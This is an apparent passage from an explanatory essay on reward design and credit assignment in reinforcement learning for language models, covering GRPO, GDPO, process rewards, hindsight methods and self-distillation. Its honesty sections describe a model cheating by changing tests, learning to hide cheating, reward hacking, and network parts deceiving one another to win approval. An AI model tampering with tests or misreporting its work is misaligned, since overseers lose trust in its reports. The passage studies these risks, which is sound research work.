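Such an agent can adapt as soon as its goals change, much as the salt-deprived rats did. Vamplew and colleagues consider this an important advantage of vector rewards, particularly for an agent that learns throughout its life.

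Even when an agent learns separate values for pleasure and sickness, learning about one can alter the other. If both estimates depend on the same perception weight, an error in the sickness estimate can change that weight and disturb the pleasure estimate. To prevent this, the designer must also decide which parts of the network each error can change.

### What adding the rewards together loses

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for using the required format. In a common method called GRPO (*group relative policy optimisation*), the model writes several answers to the same question, and the program adds up the rewards for each answer. It then calculates an *advantage*:

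A = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The division keeps the corrections similar in size across questions, but it can erase useful differences.

Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can get a reward of 1 for correctness and 1 for format. If one answer gets neither reward and the other gets one, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer gets both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. The better answer is therefore reinforced no more strongly for succeeding in both respects than for succeeding in only one.

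*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. If the worse of two answers earns neither reward and the better earns only the correctness reward, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer also earns the format reward, that reward contributes another −0.71 and +0.71, so the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41. The program then rescales all the advantages in the batch together, which preserves the difference between the two cases.

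This still produces one number per answer, so some information can disappear. Suppose three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 for correctness and 0, 0 and 1 for format. The normalised correctness rewards are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15, and the normalised format rewards are −0.58, −0.58 and +1.15. With equal weights they cancel, and the model learns nothing from the group, although Liu and colleagues offer this as a case where their method preserves a distinction that GRPO loses. The distinction would survive if one reward had a larger weight, or if the two rewards trained different things.

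Liu and colleagues first tested their method on *tool calling*, in which a model must call the right software function in the right format. They trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, five times with each method. With GDPO, its average accuracy was 32.8% and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. For a model twice the size, accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO. They also tried a simpler remedy, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, but the small model then never produced the correct format in the final test.

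The mathematics tests used two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using no more than 4,000 tokens. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
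| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO, but both made the model less accurate than before when used with the ordinary length reward. Short answers are easier to produce than correct ones, and the models learned to be brief first. A smaller model earned the full reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy temporarily fell.

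In the last two rows, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, the model became more accurate than before training, and far fewer of its answers were too long. This improvement came from making one reward depend on the other, which is almost the opposite of keeping them separate.

GDPO's advantage was usually modest, and GRPO was slightly ahead on a few tests. With a third reward for programs that ran without errors, the two methods solved about the same number of programming problems, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs. On one set of problems, 2.5% of them failed to run properly, compared with 3.9% of GRPO's. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence about much larger models. Other researchers have since used GDPO, for example to train the search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel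 Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

### Choosing the weights

Even with separate rewards, the designer must still choose how much each one counts. Liu and colleagues tried to make length less important in training the 7-billion-parameter model by reducing the weight of the length reward. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model's answers to AIME problems were too long. The number clearly rose only at 0.25. When one goal is much easier than another, its weight can therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences what the model learns. The weights had more predictable effects once only correct answers could earn the length reward.

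*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a similar choice for agents that search for information. Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 1 for its answer and another for its progress in finding useful material. One version multiplies the progress score by 0.25 and adds it to the answer score as a bonus. A perfect answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one, but the bonus can reverse the order of two partly correct answers. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 with a full bonus gets 0.85 and beats one that scores 0.8 with no bonus. To help choose the weight, the researchers checked how often different weights caused such reversals in 3,840 saved attempts.

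Normalisation can cancel the weight a designer gives to a bonus. Suppose all the answers in a group score the same apart from the bonus. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a weight of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 0.25. This can be useful, because the model still learns something from a group of equally bad answers, but a designer who meant the bonus to matter little might not expect it.

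### A separate reward for an honest report

Separate rewards can do more if they train separate outputs. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of this idea, in which a model answers a question and then reports whether it followed its instructions. According to a summary of the research paper, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking this way, with one reward for the answer and another for the report.

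Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by changing the tests, and an automatic checker mistakenly gives its answer a reward of 1. If the model lost that reward by admitting the cheating, training would teach it to hide what it did. With separate rewards for the answer and for honesty, an honest report doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. As The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* explains, the model earns the honesty reward even if its original answer was deceptive.

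A policy gradient with separate rewards can have the form

Δθ = α[A₁∇log π(answer) + A₂∇log π(report)]

where A₁ is the advantage for the answer and A₂ the advantage for the report. A dishonest report makes similar reports less likely without directly penalising the answer. If the program instead added the two rewards and applied the total to everything, the cheating answer would get credit for the honest report that followed it.

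However, the reward for the report doesn't discourage the cheating, so developers must use what they learn from the reports to fix the problem in some other way. Both outputs also come from the same network, with parameters θ, so training the report may still affect the answers. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept.

### Separate rewards for separate parts

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes proposes training different parts of a network with different rewards. He imagines an AI that is trying to invent a better solar panel. One part searches for designs, and another chooses what to tell the AI's builders. If the reward for better panels trains both parts, the AI may learn to say whatever gets its design approved, true or not. Byrnes would reward the speaking part only for clear and honest communication.

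The reasoning is the same as in his account of the songbird. He accepts that one reward would be enough if designers could make the AI want a better panel purely as a way of helping people. He thinks they probably can't be that precise, and that an AI's motives will certainly be wrong early in training, before it understands what people are. But he has no specific plan for building the divided system.

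The speaking part can describe the design accurately only if it has accurate information about what the planning part is doing, and the planning part gets no reward for providing it. If a misleading summary helps to get the panel built, the planning part may learn to produce one, and the speaking part will then repeat it as true. A designer could train the speaking part to read the planning part's internal activity directly, but the planning part's training could change that activity too.

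Byrnes agrees that the parts might learn to deceive or tamper with one another. Early in training, the planning part would be too simple to do this, and later it might understand the arrangement and approve of it. He worries most about the time in between. Conflict between parts can also be a nuisance without deception. For example, Byrnes knows a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but fear makes him turn back, and he misses the rest of the walk.

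Every additional reward also gives the learner another measure to exploit. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that a penalty for lying is really a penalty for getting caught, because the reward program can penalise only the lies it detects. Rewarding a model for confessing that it cheated has the same problem. If the program that judges the confession detects the cheating, it can reward the model for admitting it, but if it misses the cheating, it may treat a truthful confession as a mistake and reward a denial.

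A related essay, *Reward Function Design*, suggests making some rewards depend on what happens inside the network instead of only on what it visibly does. It compares this with human pride, which can reward people for acting well when nobody is watching. The essay does not claim to have a finished method.

### The kind of failure and the time of its cause

Separate rewards can shorten the search for a cause if each one trains only the choices that could plausibly have affected it. In the coin-tossing example, the eater had 360 choices to consider. If a quarter of them were about food, and a sickness signal trained only those, 90 candidates would remain. An eater who planned the choices could then identify the harmful one in seven days instead of nine.

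But the signal would still arrive at six o'clock, whichever of the 90 choices caused it. One-step TD would carry it back to lunch no faster than before, and a simple eligibility trace would still assign more credit for the illness to the toast than to the dish.

The same problem arises within a single answer from a language model. GDPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, however many rewards went into it. Suppose a model makes a mistake at token 900 of a 4,000-token solution and reaches the wrong result. Separate rewards can record that the solution was wrong but short enough and in the right format, but the 899 correct tokens before the mistake get the same advantage as the mistake.

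## Does the same difficulty arise in training language models?

A language model that makes a mistake at token 900 and is scored only at token 4,000 is in much the same position as the eater who falls ill at six. Developers still train models this way on a very large scale, with good results. They choose tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out its working and a final answer, and the checker gives the whole attempt 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

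### One mark for the whole answer

The best-known method is GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) by the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of GRPO's main purposes was to save memory. The older method, PPO, trains a second network, about the same size as the model, to estimate the value of every partial answer. This network is hard to train when only the last token gets a reward. GRPO leaves it out and compares each answer with others to the same question by normalising rewards within the group.

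Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two of them are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.73 and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.58. (This uses the standard deviation as *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) defines it, dividing by eight. Dividing by seven, as in the GDPO examples, gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

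Every token of a right answer gets +1.73, whether the answer has 500 tokens or 20,000, and every token of a wrong one gets −0.58. Even a mistake that the model later noticed and fixed gets +1.73 if the answer is right. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that GRPO's credit differs between answers but never between tokens in the same answer. *TACO* (2026) describes the effect on a model that can write and run code while it works. Training reinforces the code whenever the final answer is right, even if the code contributed nothing, and penalises good reasoning whenever a later piece of code makes the answer wrong.

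An answer's length does affect the weight of each token. The original formula averages over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a 20,000-token answer has a fortieth of the weight of a token in a 500-token answer. Some later versions average over all the tokens in the group, which removes this difference.

When two answers in eight are right, each mark carries about 0.8 bits, so the group provides about 6.5 bits to guide changes to perhaps 30,000 tokens. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) points out that the same happens if the model writes only one answer, because its reward then equals the group mean; an animal that used GRPO could therefore learn nothing from a single poisoning.

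### Why such a crude signal works

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used this method to train a model called R1-Zero, rewarding it only for a correct final answer and for the right format. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Part of the explanation is that undeserved credit tends to cancel out over many groups of answers, as false blame did for the coin-tossing eater. Suppose a group of eight answers has two right ones, which get a credit of 1.73 each, and six wrong ones, which get −0.58 each. If half of the model's answers contain the phrase "let me see", which doesn't affect the result, the phrase will on average appear in one right answer and three wrong ones, for a total credit of 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about zero. A useful step, such as drawing a diagram, might appear in both right answers and two of the wrong ones, for a total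 of 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves the general result. With large groups, the average GRPO update points in the same direction as an update that uses a separate value estimate for every token, apart from a scaling factor for each question. The result concerns averages, so it does not establish how many answers the model needs before the noise becomes small. The paper also argues that stricter tasks make good reasoning easier for the reward to pick out. For example, a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only once in a thousand times when the answer lies between 0 and 999.

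Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text, gives it a strong prior. R1-Zero could already solve some competition problems before it received any reward. If every training problem had been as hard for it as the average AIME problem, 93% of its groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one right answer. A model that produced random characters would almost never have received a reward.

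Pretraining also reduces the number of choices that matter. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a solution to a competition problem from the MATH dataset typically has 1,000 to 5,000 tokens but only 5 to 20 steps. Once the model decides to square both sides of an equation, most of the tokens that follow are routine. Picking out one step from 20 takes 4.3 bits of information, compared with 12.3 bits for one token from 5,000.

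Training R1-Zero also used 5.3 million answers, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every one of its 10,400 steps. Each right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, so all the marks together would fit in less than 700 kilobytes.

All 16 answers also start from the same question, so a difference in their marks can't come from one question being harder than another. To get the same comparison, the eater would have to go back to noon 16 times and choose lunch again. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers often use far more answers per question with GRPO than with other methods, because GRPO's advantage calculation depends entirely on this comparison.

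Training can also repeat a task many times, since a wrong answer uses up only computing time. Of the advantages described here, an animal has only the prior. It may be poisoned only once, which is nothing like the millions of attempts a model gets, and it can't return to the same meal with the same body.

### Marking each step

The most direct way to make the reward signal more detailed is to score each step of a solution separately. These scores are called *process rewards*, and they usually come from another model trained to judge steps.

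*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made the idea of marking each step popular. The researchers trained several reward models on the same solutions to mathematics problems, some with a mark for each step and others with a single mark for the whole solution. Those trained on step marks were significantly better, whether the researchers used one solution per problem or 200. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that the version trained on steps solved 78% of the test problems from MATH. Part of the advantage over checking only the final answer came from solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which the researchers thought were unusually common in this set of problems. But step marks also gave better results than whole-solution marks from a large reward model that could catch such cases.

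*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO with process rewards. This version normalises the step scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If an answer has three steps with normalised scores of +0.5, −1 and −1, the tokens in the first step get −1.5, those in the second −2, and those in the third −1. A step with a good score of its own can therefore be penalised for the steps that follow it.

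A year later, DeepSeek decided against process rewards for R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons given in the original report. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model to give the marks can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the trained model learns to get high marks without doing better work. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models of either kind for reasoning tasks. It used them for helpfulness and safety, where no simple program can check the answer, but only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

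Adding up step scores makes one kind of reward hacking easy. Suppose a short correct solution has two steps that score 0.9 each, and a longer one has three steps at 0.9 followed by a fatal error that scores 0.1. The wrong solution gets the higher total, 2.8 against 1.8. A 2025 method called PURE instead values a position by the lowest score among the steps still to come, which gives 0.9 to the correct solution and 0.1 to the wrong one.

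*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that a model can learn to score steps from data that contain only outcomes, so people do not have to mark the steps. In one approach, introduced by Math-Shepherd, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if enough of these attempts reach the right answer.

Process rewards have since returned for long tasks in which a model uses tools. *DRACO* (2026) uses rubrics (written marking criteria) that change during training. It keeps GRPO's reward and its comparison between attempts, but gives each step its own advantage.

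### Starting again from the middle

A learner can also measure the value of a partial answer directly, by finishing it many times. Suppose the model has written 899 correct tokens, and six out of eight new endings from that point reach the right answer. After it writes the faulty step, only one in eight does. The step reduced the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.125, so it gets a credit of about −0.63. The earlier steps barely changed that chance, so they get almost no credit.

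VinePPO, published in 2025, applies this principle by replacing PPO's value network with average rewards from new endings. It did better than ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems, but generating the endings takes extra computation. Eight at every token of a 4,000-token solution would mean 32,000 endings, although eight at each of 20 steps would mean only 160.

This method requires returning to an intermediate point. That is easy when the model only writes text, though *From Reasoning to Agentic* warns that feeding the same text back in may not restore exactly the same internal state. It is much harder when the model is an *agent*, meaning that it acts over many turns by searching the web, running programs or sending messages. A web page may have changed since the first visit, and resetting a simulated computer can take minutes. The method is impossible with animals, because nobody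 can return an animal's body to the state it was in earlier.

### One decision per turn

*From Reasoning to Agentic* gives typical sizes for different tasks.

| Task | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 |
| Simulated household tasks and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 | 5–20 |
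| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 or more |

Repairing software takes many times as many tokens as solving an AIME math problem but has a similar number of decision points, so length is only part of what makes credit assignment harder for agents. Agents also depend on things they can't see, and a single action can rarely be checked on its own. A search query, for example, can look sensible and still find nothing useful.

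In a failed run, GRPO penalizes a wrong tool call on the third turn no more than the dozens of good actions after it. RAGEN reports that agents trained this way could fall into an "echo trap", in which they kept repeating the same safe actions. One remedy is to treat each turn as a single action and estimate its value. AgentPRM does this with temporal-difference (TD) learning because re-running an agent's environment is so resource-intensive, and reports that this needed about an eighth as many samples as training on re-runs.

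GiGPO (2025) extends GRPO's comparisons to single steps. *GraphHCA* (2026) explains that GiGPO finds states that several attempts reached, then compares how those attempts turned out after different actions there. GiGPO needs no value network or re-runs, and it beat GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop.

However, few attempts may pass through any one state. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that rare actions that happened to succeed can then get far too much credit. Suppose eight attempts reach the same page of an online shop. Seven click on the first product and three of those succeed, while one clicks on the second product and succeeds. The success rates are 43% and 100%, but the 100% rests on a single attempt. To correct for this, Li and colleagues move estimates based on few attempts closer to the average. If the learner adds two imaginary attempts to each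 action, one successful and one not, the rates become 44% and 67%, and the gap falls from 57 percentage points to 22.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with the noise by mixing credit for the whole attempt with credit for each step. Its method sets the mixture for each decision according to how improbable the response was under the model that produced it. This method had the highest average success rates of those compared on ALFWorld and WebShop.

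Dividing credit as finely as possible isn't always best. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) compared credit for each action with credit for each token, using the same training budget and three runs of each version. Credit per action scored 6.6 percentage points higher on ALFWorld and 6.0 higher on WebShop, but only 0.5 higher on a question-answering task that involved searching. With credit per token, parts of a single command can get different credit even though the command only works as a whole. Minsky saw a similar weakness in Friedberg's program, which rewarded instructions one at a time.

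### Looking back with the result in hand

Hindsight methods measure how much more likely an action becomes once the outcome is known. A language model can choose among so many possible sentences that a separate network for estimating this is hard to train. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the language model itself instead. The model first chooses an action before the outcome is available. Afterwards, the training program adds the outcome to the model's input and calculates the probability the model now gives the same action. If the probability of opening a certain drawer rises from 20% to 40% once the successful outcome is added, the ratio is 2, and the action gets extra credit.

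The method needs no re-runs or value network, but like earlier hindsight methods, it can assign credit to a coincidental event that the model misidentifies as a cause.

*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* uses hindsight to learn from a single attempt. It replaces the group average with an expected reward b, fixed beforehand from the training history, and gives token j the advantage

Aⱼ = (R − b) · wⱼ

where R is the reward and wⱼ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on what happened later in the attempt. If b is 0.25 and the answer is wrong, a token with a weight of 1 gets −0.25 and a token with a weight of 0.1 gets −0.025. This is closer to the animal's situation than GRPO is, since an animal also meets an illness with expectations from its earlier life. But the method still learns over many questions, each with its own attempt, whereas a rat can reject saccharin for weeks after a single illness.

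### Feedback in words

When a program fails, the computer usually reports details of the error, such as a division by zero on line 73. Training on only a right-or-wrong mark discards this information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method designed to use it.

In one of their examples, a model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and its code includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The training program gives this feedback to a copy of the model, the *self-teacher*, which reads the original answer again and assigns a new probability to each token. The advantage of a token is

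A = log [P(token | question, feedback) / P(token | question)]

Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.8 to the token that made the range too long, and the self-teacher gives it 0.1. Its advantage is log(0.1/0.8) = −2.1. For the rest of the code, the two probabilities are nearly the same, so the advantages are close to zero. The feedback does not say which token to change, but the model already understands enough about programming to work it out. (In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model instead writes a second answer after reading the feedback, then learns to produce that answer the first time.)

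A model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.8% on programming contest problems when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. With SDPO, it matched GRPO's final score after writing a quarter as many answers. To test whether the gain came from the richer feedback or the finer credit, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in it got the same number. This version still beat GRPO, but the full version did better, so both the feedback and the finer credit seemed to help. The method depends on a capable model. Its advantage was small with small models, and one with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

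Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* that the original test reused the training problems and held back only some of the checks. They split the problems in half, trained three models on one half, and tested them on the other. The table gives the change in accuracy on the new problems, in percentage points.

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
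| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO improved the models on the problems they had trained on, and after 80 training steps it was ahead of GRPO, as in the original study. With the two Qwen models, GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps.

They also trained a model on one subject at a time and tested it on others. After training on biology, chemistry, physics or materials science, SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. After training on the use of software tools, however, SDPO produced a small gain and GRPO a small loss. Hübotter and colleagues had found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they had trained on programming and tested more general abilities.

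The two groups also interpret answer length differently. In one chemistry example, the model trained with SDPO used 764 tokens and the one trained with GRPO used 5,549, many of them on phrases like "Hmm" and "Wait". Hübotter and colleagues regard these as filler, but Adhinarta and colleagues cite evidence that such words help a model notice and correct its mistakes. A self-teacher that has already seen the solution has little need for them, so a model that imitates it may learn to stop checking its work. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, SDPO improved faster at first, then levelled off below GRPO on two mathematics competitions.

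Written feedback may be most useful when every answer in the group is wrong, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from. *I-SDPO* (2026) relies on the self-teacher in this early phase and on the ordinary reward once the model starts to succeed. It averaged 70.3% on science questions, 4.6 points more than SDPO alone and 13.6 more than GRPO. The test used one model and one collection of questions, so doubts remain about how well such gains transfer to new subjects.

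### Does finer credit help more on longer tasks?

*How Much, Then Where* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the effect of attempt length. It divides credit first among an agent's actions and then among the tokens of each action, and compares this with a method that starts from uniform credit for the whole attempt. The results below are for ALFWorld. The last column, calculated from the success rates, adjusts for short attempts having less room for improvement.

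| Actions in the attempt | Success, uniform credit | Success, finer credit | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 94.2% | 94.6% | 7% |
| 6–10 | 92.1% | 93.5% | 18% |
| 11–20 | 88.4% | 91.8% | 29% |
| 21 or more | 82.6% | 88.2% | 32% |

The gain grows steadily with length, and the method's largest overall gains came in ScienceWorld, which had the longest tasks of the three environments tested. But the ALFWorld figures come from a single training run. They also group attempts by the number of actions the agent took, which depends on both the task and how well the agent was doing, so each row may compare the two methods on different tasks.

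Evidence of this quality is common in the field. *From Reasoning to Agentic* audited 42 papers on new credit assignment methods. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the other 27 reported repeated training runs. The survey did not rank the methods because the papers used such different models, tasks and budgets.

Most developers still give every token of an answer the same signal, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), although one variant, GRPO-λ, brings back eligibility traces. *DeepSeek-R1* argues for rewarding only the outcome, because reasoning patterns defined by people may limit what a model discovers, and with the right incentives the model can develop its own strategies. During training, R1-Zero began to check its work and try other approaches, though it was not rewarded specifically for either.

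R1-Zero's results are strong evidence that outcome rewards can be enough for problems with checkable answers, even when the answers are tens of thousands of tokens long. They do not show that uniform credit is efficient, because DeepSeek did not report training an equally large model with finer credit. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer can generate many answers and score each one once, or generate fewer and work out which steps mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* found no paper that systematically compares these choices. It conjectures that extra answers are the better use of computing for short reasoning problems, and finer credit for long agent tasks.
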